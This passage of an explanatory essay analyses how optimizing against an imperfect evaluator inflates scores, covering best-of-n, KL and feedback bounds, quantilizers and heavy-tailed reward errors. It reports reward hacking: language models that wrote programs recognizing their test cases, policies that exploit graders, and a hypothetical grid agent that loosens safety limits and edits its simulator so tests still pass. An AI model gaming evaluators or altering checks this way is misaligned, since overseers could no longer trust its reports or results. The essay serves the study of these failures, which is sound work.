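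Senn's alternative is a hierarchical model, in which the candidates come in groups and each group's average is uncertain. For the street argument, a group could be all the drafts written from one prompt. Suppose half the variance in true value lies between prompts and half within them, with the error variance still 1. A single draft that scores 3.3 has an expected true value of 1.65, as before. If 3.3 is the best score among 64 drafts from one prompt, the expected true value of that draft is about 1.3. A single draft that scores 3.3 suggests a good prompt, but if none of 64 drafts scores higher, the prompt is probably not much above average.

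The effect can also go the other way if the reader sees the losing scores. In Senn's numerical example, the error variance is 0.5, the top score is 3 and the other scores average 1. If the candidates aren't grouped, the top scorer's expected true value is 2. If all members of a group have the same true value, his formula gives 1.6 with one other candidate and 1.01 with 99 others, because the other scores are then repeat measurements of the same value. If three quarters of the variance in true values lies within the group, 99 others raise the figure to 2.19, because their scores are evidence that the group is better than usual, so the reader can't work out which way to adjust from the number of candidates alone.

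Even the simple prior requires a correction when the candidates share one true value. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) imagines taking 200 measurements of a single treatment, splitting them at random into ten samples and reporting the highest sample mean. For the street argument, this would mean showing one draft to ten people and quoting the most favourable rating. If the ten raters' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error averages 1.54.

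In a short reply to that post, Dawid wrote that when someone selects after looking at the data, the conclusions can become far more sensitive to the choice of prior. The shrinkage formula shows why. Suppose the reader thinks the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. For a draft that scores 1, she expects a true value of 0.8 when she should expect 0.5. For one that scores 3.3, she expects 2.64 when she should expect 1.65. Her estimate is too high by 0.3 for the first draft and by 0.99 for the second, so selecting the highest-scoring drafts also selects the ones she overestimates most.

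### When the count does matter

Dropping n from the calculation is correct for someone who knows the exact score and how good outputs with that score are on average, but most people don't know both.

A reader who takes the winner's score at face value will overestimate its value by an average amount that can be predicted from the number of drafts. When value and error vary equally, that amount is 0.73 for the best of four drafts and 1.66 for the best of 64. Corrections for the number of trials in finance address a similar problem.

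The number of drafts also matters when she learns only that a draft was approved. Suppose approval means a score above 2. An approved first draft has an expected true value of 1.32, compared with 1.66 for an approved best-of-64 draft, because the winner usually exceeds the threshold by a wider margin. The longer search therefore raises the expected true value of an approved draft, even though it also raises the error. In the opening version of the street example, a longer search lowered the expected true value because the approval model ranked blind-spot drafts above sound ones.

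A reader may have learned the relation between score and value from ordinary outputs, few of which score as high as selected ones. If she carefully checks 100 first drafts, only about one will score above 3.3, the average for the best of 64. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 on average, and roughly one first draft in 1,700 does that well. The more drafts the winner was chosen from, the further she has to extrapolate, so her formula may be accurate for ordinary drafts but little more than a guess for selected ones.

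The proof also fails if later candidates respond to earlier verdicts. Suppose a writer starts with a draft of average quality and learns that the evaluator reacts strongly to openings. He writes 64 versions that differ only in the opening, which changes her impression but not the quality of the argument. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring version scores 2.34 on average, and all of it is error. Under the halving rule, that version's estimated true value would be 1.17. A writer who keeps whatever won approval last time can end up with even more error in his score, because he carries the evaluator's mistakes from one version to the next and adds to them.

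### A first pass on try 40

The number of tries can also be evidence of how hard the task was. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The task is equally likely to be easy, with half of all attempts correct, or hard, with 1% correct. Someone submits attempts until one passes.

On the first try, the probability of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255. The probability of a wrong answer that passes is 0.05 × 0.745, or about 0.037. An answer that passes on the first try is therefore right about 87% of the time (0.255/0.292).

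If the first pass comes on try 40, the 39 failures before it are evidence of how hard the task is. An attempt fails with probability 0.475 on an easy task and 0.9405 on a hard one, so the chance of 39 failures in a row is less than one in a trillion if the task is easy and about 9% if it is hard. The task is therefore almost certainly hard. On a hard task, 1% of attempts are right and pass, and 4.95% are wrong and pass, so a pass is right about 17% of the time (0.01/0.0595).

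| First pass on try | Chance that the task is hard, given the earlier failures | Chance that the passing answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 66% | 81% |
| 3 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 18% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 17% |

A wrong output is no more likely to pass the test on the fortieth try than on the first. If we already knew that the task was hard, a pass would be right 17% of the time on any try, and the number of tries would again make no difference. It matters here because we don't know whether the task is hard, and the number of tries is evidence about that. We have nearly all of that evidence by try 10, so the last 30 tries barely change the answer.

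A label that gives only the budget is much less useful. If we know only that the person allowed up to 40 tries and got a pass, the answer is right about 58% of the time. That average includes both quick passes on easy tasks, which deserve confidence, and late passes on hard ones, which don't.

### Resampling code until it passes

Similarly, programmers who use language models often generate solutions until one passes a set of automated tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often the passing solutions were wrong on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. The original tests acted as the evaluator, and much larger sets of hidden tests supplied the true value. For most models, they had 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and at least 50 to each MBPP problem.

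In one HumanEval problem, a program must return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution also turned every number into an integer, so that 2.5 became 2. The solution passed the original tests, which used only integers.

More tries can't raise accuracy above the share of passing solutions that are right. This ceiling varied greatly between models. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed, and in many cases even unlimited tries would not have made a weaker model as accurate as a strong model's single attempt. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect a lower ceiling for weaker models even if the tests catch the same share of every model's mistakes. In the example above, with the same test, a passing solution is right 95% of the time when half the attempts are right, and 17% of the time when 1% are. A reader who knows how good the source usually is at such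 tasks may learn more from that than from the number of tries.

The proportion of passing solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to most problems being either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they describe HumanEval as 58% easy problems, on which 87% of attempts are right, and 42% hard ones, on which 13% are. The tests pass a quarter of wrong solutions. From these figures we can calculate that the first solution to pass is right about 84% of the time if it comes on the first try, 58% if it comes on the second, and 38% if it comes on the fifth.

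So giving up early can be the best choice even when computing is free. Suppose a right solution has value 1 and a wrong one that passes has value −c. Another try is worthwhile only while the chance that a pass would be right exceeds c/(1 + c). If c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and the calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives a limit of two tries. In the experiments, with c = 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. If c was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all.

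Passing solutions that were wrong also tended to be worse at things the tests didn't cover, such as following instructions about variable names and comments. A reviewer could use these signs alongside the count. These results all come from short programming problems with tests written by people, and the paper assumes that the larger test sets catch every error. If they miss some, the true discount is larger.

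The pattern also varied across models. With more tries, the share of wrong solutions among the passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Many more tries were therefore worthwhile for those two families, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

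## Worst-case limits on how far selection can mislead

Using the shrinkage formula requires knowing how scores relate to true value. Other results hold without that knowledge, even when the search directly targets the evaluator's mistakes. They give an upper bound on the discount rather than an estimate, and they depend only on how strong the optimization is and a few facts about the base policy's outputs.

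### How far the average error can move

We assume, as before, that the evaluator's errors average zero over the base policy's outputs. We also assume that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, meaning that the average of e^(t·error) over those outputs is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every number t. The errors may depend on the true value in any way.

Under these assumptions, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy has an average error of at most σ√(2K). The proof uses the entropy inequality, which follows from the first two steps.

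1. Take any quantity f that depends on the output, and let A be the average of e^f under the base policy. Multiply each output's base probability by e^f/A. The results add up to one, so they form a new policy.
2. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from this new policy works out at K + log A, minus the average of f under the optimized policy. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the average of f is at most K + log A.
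3. Now let f be t times the error, for some positive t. The assumption about tails makes log A at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t, we find that the average error is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This expression is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and they add up to σ√(2K).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument to prove an upper limit on how much true reward a policy can gain, and adds a separate limit that depends on the amount of preference data. Mroueh proves the same kind of limit for gains in the evaluator's score.

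For the best of 64 drafts, K is 3.17 nats and the bound is 2.52σ. The normal model in the previous section gives the average errors to compare with this bound.

| Error variance (true values have variance 1) | Winner's average error | In units of σ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.05σ | 2.52σ |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.66σ | 2.52σ |
| 4 | 4.19 | 2.10σ | 2.52σ |
| Any, if all true values are equal | 2.34σ | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |

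The bound is loose when real differences in quality decide the winner and fairly tight when errors do. No better bound is possible from K and σ alone, because if errors are normal, a policy that shifts their whole distribution up by 2.52σ has a KL divergence of exactly 3.17 nats. An optimizer would have to select on the errors themselves to do this, which it might do if it knew the reader's blind spots.

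The bound covers reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n, and it grows slowly, to 4.5σ at 10 nats and 6.3σ at 20. It also limits how far optimization can reduce true value. If the true values of first drafts have normal-like tails, no policy at 3.17 nats can lower the average true value by more than 2.52 of their standard deviations. The bound applies to the average over everything a policy produces, so it doesn't give the discount for one text with a known score.

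### Selection bias in data analysis

Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root pattern to Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), which considers an analyst who calculates many results from one dataset, looks at them and reports one. If the errors have normal-like tails, the reported result overstates the truth by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information between the results and the choice. Mutual information measures how much the choice depends on chance features of the data. It is zero if the analyst chooses beforehand, or chooses using one part of the data and estimates using an independent part.

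If 64 results are equally good and the analyst reports the highest, I is log 64, or 4.16 nats, and the bound is 2.88σ. This is a little looser than the 2.52σ we get from the KL divergence of the winner. If she reports one of the top eight at random, I drops to log(64/8) and the bound drops to 2.04σ. Choosing less precisely therefore reduces the possible bias, but it gives up some real quality.

Unlike a count of candidates, I is smaller when one option is clearly best. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, I is log 3 and the bound is 1.48 standard deviations, compared with an actual disappointment of 0.85. When the options are two standard deviations apart, the same one wins 92% of the time. I is then less than 0.3 nats, and the bound falls to about 0.75, compared with an actual disappointment of 0.21. But an outsider can't calculate I without knowing how often the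 choice would change if someone repeated the measurements.

Averaging several people's ratings also lowers the bound. If ten people rate every draft and their errors are independent with the same σ, the average rating has an error parameter of σ/√10, and the bound for the best of 64 drafts falls from 2.52σ to 0.80σ. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all ten people share.

Heavier tails weaken all these limits. For one class of somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term cK to the bound, where c measures how heavy the tails are. If c equals σ, the bound for the best of 64 rises from 2.52σ to 5.7σ. For still heavier tails, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the base policy in KL divergence and still exploit the evaluator severely.

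### Rare outputs that fool the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator scores drafts correctly except for one in a million, which she overrates by 10 points. The standard deviation of her errors is only 0.01 points. Using that figure as σ would imply that the best of 64 drafts has an average error of at most 0.025 points, but this bound is invalid because her errors meet the condition on tails only if σ is at least about 1.9 points. A sample of several thousand first drafts would probably not reveal the problem, because it would contain none of the overrated ones.

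Best-of-n has a simpler worst-case limit, because it makes no class of outputs more than n times as likely. If the base policy produces drafts that fool the evaluator with probability p, the probability that the winner is such a draft is at most np. If p is one in a million, the best of 64 drafts fools her at most 0.0064% of the time, and its average error is at most 0.00064 points. The limit on the probability holds no matter how much she overrates such drafts.

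A KL limit is far weaker. Let x be the probability that some other policy produces a draft that fools her. For a given x, the policy with the smallest KL divergence makes all such drafts x/p times as likely and all other drafts (1−x)/(1−p) times as likely, so that

KL = x·log(x/p) + (1−x)·log((1−x)/(1−p))

When p is one in a million and x is 27%, the first term is 0.27 × log 270,000, or 3.38, and the second is 0.73 × log 0.73, or −0.23. The total is 3.15 nats, just under the limit of 3.17 nats for best-of-64. When x is 28%, the total is 3.28 nats, which exceeds the limit. A policy no further from the base policy than best-of-64 could therefore fool the evaluator up to about 27% of the time. The same calculation for other base rates gives the following ceilings.

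| Base rate of drafts that fool the evaluator | Ceiling for best-of-64 | Ceiling for any policy at 3.17 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 42% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000064% | 18% |

From top to bottom, the base rate and the ceiling for best-of-64 both fall by a factor of ten million. The ceiling under the KL limit falls by less than a factor of five, because x can't exceed (K + log 2)/log(1/p), and log(1/p) grows very slowly as p shrinks.

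*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, draws a similar conclusion. Its bound guarantees a low probability of exploiting the checker only when both the base rate and the KL divergence are small. For a KL limit alone to keep one-in-a-million drafts to 1% of outputs, it must be about 0.08 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats from picking the better of two drafts. At the 10 nats that OpenAI found typical of reinforcement learning before true value began to fall, such drafts could make up as much as 76% of outputs. Picking the best of 60,000 drafts has about the same KL divergence but limits them to 6%.

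Other divergences fall between these extremes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) recommends limiting the Rényi divergence instead of KL. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio among selected outputs. That average is about 32 for best-of-64. If a policy produces the one-in-a-million drafts (p = 10⁻⁶) with probability x, its average ratio is at least x²/p. A policy with an average ratio of 32 could therefore produce them at most 0.57% of the time.

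KL divergence is therefore a reasonable basis for a discount when errors are moderate and spread over many outputs, so that their average matters. To guard against a rare output that would mislead her badly, the reader needs a limit on the largest density ratio. Best-of-n provides this limit automatically, but a training run with a reported KL of 3 or 10 nats does not. In this respect, the approval-trained version of the street argument is harder to trust than the best of 64 drafts.

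### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a decision rule called the quantilizer on this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. This makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected cost is the sum of each output's probability times its cost, so if no cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Sampling from the top 10% can multiply expected cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100.

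Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among the strategies that keep costs this low. If nobody knows which outputs are harmful, the guarantee has to hold even when a single output carries all the cost, so every density ratio must be at most 1/q. A policy gets the highest average score within that limit by making the best-scoring outputs 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does. For example, best-of-64 and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/64 both have a maximum ratio of 64. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's outputs average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64.

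*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that plain best-of-n exploits an imperfect reward model when n is large. This fits the np limit, which becomes useless once n approaches 1/p. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by penalizing density ratios above a chosen maximum. The best policy under that penalty is the base policy restricted to outputs above a score threshold, which is in effect a quantilizer.

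The same idea lets someone draw many more drafts without raising the ceiling on the risk. Suppose she draws 6,400 and picks one of the top 100 at random. The batch contains 6,400p fooling drafts on average, and each has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being picked, so the chance of picking a fooling draft is still at most 64p. The ceiling depends only on the share of drafts that make the cut, here 1 in 64. Drawing more drafts at that share makes the cut-off more precise.

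In practice, it is difficult to know p, the fraction of first drafts that would fool the reader. For the best of 64 drafts to fool the reader at most 1% of the time, p must be below 1 in 6,400. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to check about 19,000 first drafts and find none that would fool the reader. The checker would also have to recognize misleading drafts that the reader cannot, and it would be simpler to have such a checker check the selected draft.

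The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base policy that learned to imitate a trusted one, such as a careful human writer. An imitator that doesn't know enough to rule an action out has to give it a meaningful probability, even if the trusted person would never take it. Suppose the trusted writer would produce a certain manipulative argument once in a billion drafts, and the imitator does so once in a thousand. The limit for the best of 64 is then 64 times the imitator's rate, or 6.4%. More training data helps little, because in the paper's setting the KL limit that keeps the system safe can rise only extremely slowly as the data grow.

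MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Hackenburg and colleagues' procedure, which chose among at least 12 replies at every turn, helps show why. If there are exactly 12 candidates at each of ten turns, and each candidate has a probability of at most p of being misleading, the chance of choosing at least one misleading reply is at most 120p. But if the harm requires a particular sequence of ten replies, the limits for each turn multiply. Selection could then make that sequence 12^10 (about 62 billion) times as likely, so the limit gives hardly any protection.

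### Repeated feedback

All the limits for best-of-n assume that the candidates don depend on how earlier ones scored. In a search with feedback, the searcher can use previous verdicts to shape each new version. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a bound for this case that depends on how much information the searcher receives.

In his model, the evaluator is a set of N test cases drawn at random, and a version's score is its average over those cases. Its true value is the average over all the cases that could have been drawn. Let B be the width of the range of possible scores on one case, and let k be the number of bits of feedback over the whole search. A yes or no answer is one bit. With probability at least 1 − β, no version's score exceeds its true value by more than

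r = B·√(((k+1)·log 2 + log(1/β))/(2N))

For large k, r grows as √(k/N). The proof treats an adaptive search as a choice from a long but fixed list.

1. Apart from its own random choices, which have nothing to do with the test cases, the searcher's next version depends only on the feedback so far. With k bits of feedback, there are at most 2^(k+1) versions that it could ever submit, including the starting one.
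2. We could write out this whole list before anyone draws the test cases. For any single version on it, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is too high by more than r to e^(−2Nr²/B²).
3. The chance that this happens to at least one version is at most the number of versions times that figure. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

The searcher's skill and intentions don't affect the result. But two searches can both be labeled "best of 64" and have very different limits, even if each tests 64 versions on 500 cases, scored from 0 to 100, with β at 5%. If the searcher writes all 64 versions beforehand, the list has 64 entries and the best score can be too high by at most 8.5 points. If the searcher gets a yes or no after each version and uses it to write the next, k is 64 and the limit is 22 points.

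More detailed feedback raises the limit further. In Gallego's example, a searcher runs ten rounds and wants a score accurate to within a tenth of the range. With one bit of feedback per round, about 530 test cases are enough. If the searcher sees three numbers at full computer precision each round, k is 1,920 and the test needs about 67,000 cases. With only three cases, as in his experiments, r is larger than the whole range even for one-bit feedback, so the bound guarantees nothing.

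Gallego credits the upper bound to earlier work on adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens when people repeatedly use the same data. He cites *The reusable holdout* by Dwork and colleagues (2015) and *The Ladder* by Blum and Hardt (2015) for showing that optimizing against a held-out test set destroys its statistical guarantees and proposing ways to restore them. *VERSE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a program that rewrites the software around an AI agent, and points out that the bound doesn't depend on the length or content of what the program writes.

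Gallego also describes a search that achieves this growth rate, which proves that the rate can't be improved in general. Suppose a program can tell which of 12 equally common kinds of case it is working on, and can do better on some kinds by doing worse on others. In a random set of 48 cases, some kinds will appear more often than others. The searcher groups the kinds into six pairs and asks, for each pair, whether a program that favours one kind over the other scores higher than a neutral program. The six yes-or-no answers show which kind is more common in each pair, and the final program favours those six kinds. Its gains and losses cancel over all possible cases, so its true value is the same as the neutral program's. On a 100-point scale, its score can still be at least 3 points too high on average, and the excess was about 14 points in Gallego's simulations. In his experiments, language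 models wrote programs that recognized their test cases without being told to cheat.

This attack requires a program that can tell the cases apart. Gallego shows that if the cases come from a range too large to list, a program that recognizes individual values gains almost nothing. A program that sorts the values into broad groups can still gain a lot.

Restricting feedback can lower the limit. Over 40 rounds of yes-or-no feedback, the searcher could submit any of about a trillion versions. If the search has to stop at the third "yes", only about 10,700 versions are possible, and r falls by more than a third. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops a similar method for AI agents that modify themselves. The agent learns only whether the evaluator accepted each change, and the method accounts for every possible history of these decisions. The paper also notes that people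 who reuse real benchmarks often overfit less than worst-case theory predicts, so treating r as the expected discount would usually be too pessimistic.

If a developer revises the street argument using the reactions of 500 readers, the feedback bound limits how far their average approval can exceed the wider public's, but not how far the public's approval can exceed the argument's soundness. Readers who share a blind spot would give the same misleading verdict in every fresh sample. If the developer tests the argument on a single reader, N is 1, so r is already larger than the whole rating scale before she gives any feedback.

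## When a small amount of optimization is enough to break the evaluator

The σ√(2K) limit on the average error holds only if very large errors are extremely rare. If they are common enough, no such limit exists, and a policy can get an enormous average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of a value above x when x is large. If errors are normally distributed, about one draft in 3.5 million has an error more than 5 standard deviations above the mean, and errors more than 10 standard deviations above it practically never occur. If an evaluator instead overrates every draft by at least 1 point, and a fraction 1/x³ of drafts by more than x points, she overrates one draft in 1,000 by more than 10 points and one in a million by more than 100.

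*Catastrophic Goodhart* defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that P(error > x)·e^(ax) grows without limit for every positive a. Power laws such as 1/x³ have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has light ones.

A score is the sum of true value and error, so what a very high score means depends on the tails of both. If both have normal tails, a very high score usually combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error, because two moderately rare events are more likely than one extremely rare event. With heavy tails, a single extreme event is more likely, so when errors have much heavier tails than true values, a very high score is nearly always due to error.

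Suppose true values are normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the errors, and someone keeps the first draft that scores above a threshold. The table compares normally distributed errors of variance 1 with the invented evaluator's errors.

| Share of first drafts that pass | KL in nats | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
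| 2.8% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.11% | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.0037% | 10.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The heavy-tailed errors have a variance of 0.75, so an ordinary accuracy check would rate the second evaluator as slightly more consistent than the first. She does almost as well as the first under moderate selection, but under strict selection the drafts she chooses are hardly better than random ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that if error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted outputs returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises. If error instead has tails lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

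### High scores at almost no KL divergence

Training can do worse than selecting outputs by a threshold, because it can make a few extreme outputs more likely and leave the rest alone. The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* constructs a policy that does this.

1. Choose a large number t, and let p be the share of base-policy drafts that the evaluator overrates by more than t points.
2. Make those drafts appear with probability c/t, for some fixed c, and keep the relative frequencies of all other drafts unchanged.
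3. The overrated drafts add at least c points to the average error, because each has an error above t and they appear c/t of the time.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(c/(tp)). If the errors are heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

For the invented evaluator with c = 10, the figures are as follows.

| t | Probability of a draft overrated by more than t | KL in nats |
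|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

Every policy in the table has an average error at least 10 points higher than the base policy's. From the second row on, the policies' KL divergence from the base policy is below 0.19 nats, the divergence produced by picking the better of two drafts. True value hardly changes, because almost all the outputs are ordinary drafts. If true values have normal tails, the σ√(2K) limit allows their average to shift by at most 0.07 standard deviations in the last row. The construction fails when errors are normal, because log(1/p) then grows with the square of t and the KL divergence rises.

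The researchers call this outcome catastrophic because the optimization achieves nothing, not because the outputs become harmful. They also prove that it is avoidable when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. In that case, if a developer trains for score minus a KL penalty and gradually relaxes the penalty, the average true value rises without limit, provided that true value has no maximum.

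The heavy-tail construction shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow during ordinary training. They worry more about what happens when developers cap the KL divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the score while adding little KL divergence. Once the average score is very high, lowering the quality of normal answers barely reduces it, and the KL divergence this frees up allows further exploits under the cap.

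Best-of-n cannot follow this route, because it makes no class of drafts more than n times as likely, but heavy-tailed errors still harm it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* considers errors whose tails shrink like e^(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The largest of n such errors grows as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 64 drafts to 4,096 doubles log n, which multiplies the largest error by about 1.4 when θ is 2, as for normal errors, and by about 4 when θ is one half. In the paper's training experiments, a penalty on high-order Rényi divergence limited extreme scores better than a KL penalty did, and kept the reward model's scores closer to the gold reward model's.

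### Accurate judgment of the best drafts can make things worse

The reassuring results for light tails assume that errors are independent of true value, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example of how easily they fail without that assumption. True values are normal with variance 1. The evaluator judges drafts perfectly when their true value is below −1 or above 1. Between −1 and 1, her errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. She is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and her errors have light tails.

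Selection still stops working, because an excellent draft can reach a very high score only if it really is that good, whereas a mediocre one needs only a large error, which is much more common. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted drafts come from the mediocre range. The paper gives the limit of their average true value as zero, but it should be 1, because the drafts at the top of that range need the smallest errors to pass. Either way, the average stops improving. If the errors of variance 4 had applied to all drafts, the average would have kept rising with the threshold, so an evaluator who is more accurate about the best work can be easier to exploit.

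*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which low-value outputs tend to receive the largest errors. Optimizing the score then drives true value to zero. This happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what a rule based on tails alone would predict.

### A test on two reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

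Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The probability that Llama would produce the highest-scoring sequence the algorithm found is about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. Keeping only high-scoring drafts would raise the average far more at the same divergence. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at low divergence that the heavy-tail construction requires.

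The evidence is limited. The researchers tested no human judges, and their sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. A better search might also find higher scores. The test measured scores rather than the errors that the theorems are about. The researchers consider light-tailed scores a strong sign of light-tailed errors, although the two can differ in unusual cases.

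If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimization. The researchers suggest that the errors depended on true value, perhaps because people dislike the features that earn undeserved reward. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### A capped score is no guarantee

A 10-point scale limits how much a reader can overrate an argument. *Catastrophic Goodhart* recommends bounded scores for this reason, but warns that a cap can distort the goal. For example, if a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the program has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

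*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes a failure that can occur even when every score lies between 0 and 1. The base policy in its main theorem is an idealized imitator of a trusted person. The imitator considers every program that might describe how this person behaves, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the person.

1. Take any of these programs and add an instruction to start maximizing the score after some event that has never happened.
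2. If the instruction takes D bits to write, the modified program starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. When the event happens, modified programs therefore still hold at least 2^(−D) of the total weight. A policy that now always maximizes the score has a KL divergence of at most D bits from the imitator.

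If D is 20, the limit is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, for everything the system does afterwards, regardless of how many actions it takes or how safely the trusted person would have behaved. A KL allowance that looks small when spread over a long series of actions might be enough for the system to abandon the imitated behaviour completely.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind. In 2024, the researchers thought current systems were too weak to show the exact failure. But they trained a model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, a large open model, and found that it exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

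### The case for distrusting optimized outputs altogether

Most of the results so far treat errors like noise in a measuring instrument. People who favour wholesale distrust think this is wrong for a capable optimizer, because a system built to maximize a grade searches for anything that produces a high one, whether good work or a way to fool the grader. The errors in what it finds are therefore directed at fooling the grader.

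On this view, an evaluator's good record is weak evidence that its judgment will hold up under stronger optimization. A newspaper editor may have judged letters well for 20 years, but people wrote those letters with ordinary skill and limited time. Human judgment developed under roughly that much pressure from other people, and there is no reason to expect it to withstand far more. Once a text contains manipulation of superhuman quality, the editor's rating may no longer be related to the text's quality in the usual way, and she can't learn the new relation from ordinary letters.

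A discount wouldn't solve the problem either, since a wide enough search will also find texts for which the discount is too small. Adding a second grader to check the first gives the search one more thing to exploit. Supporters of this view conclude that developers shouldn't build systems whose goal is to be rated highly, because nobody can safely evaluate everything such a system might propose.

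In the street example, the argument assumes that some texts would badly mislead the reader, that the approval model ranks them above honest drafts, and that the search can find them. Its proponents accept that the danger depends on the search. Someone choosing among three plans will lose little to her own errors, and a system with only a few possible actions has little opportunity to exploit anyone.

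If the draws in the search are independent and misleading texts are rare enough among first drafts, the np bound justifies considerable trust, however clever the misleading texts are.

A directed search can get around this protection. In 1,000 rounds, the token-changing algorithm found a sequence with a probability of e^(−1,340), which no feasible number of independent drafts would have produced. Even picking the best of a million drafts gives a KL divergence of less than 13 nats. A discount based on the number of attempts would greatly underestimate how unusual the sequence was, while its density ratio would have shown this immediately. There is strong reason to distrust step counts in a directed search, and less reason to distrust a limit on how much likelier any output may become.

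Even that example doesn't show that people are easy to exploit. The sequence raised the score by only two or three points, and a human reader would notice it because it was nearly as improbable as a random string of tokens. Manipulation in fluent prose would be harder to spot and might be much more common among first drafts. The choice between discounting and complete distrust depends largely on how common it is, which none of the work described here measures.

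### When the objective leaves too much out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument about systems that act in the world. It considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected score, where the score depends only on the outcome. The designer must fix the scoring rule in advance, by writing it or training it on human feedback, without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to cause.

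One example is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the grid software still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

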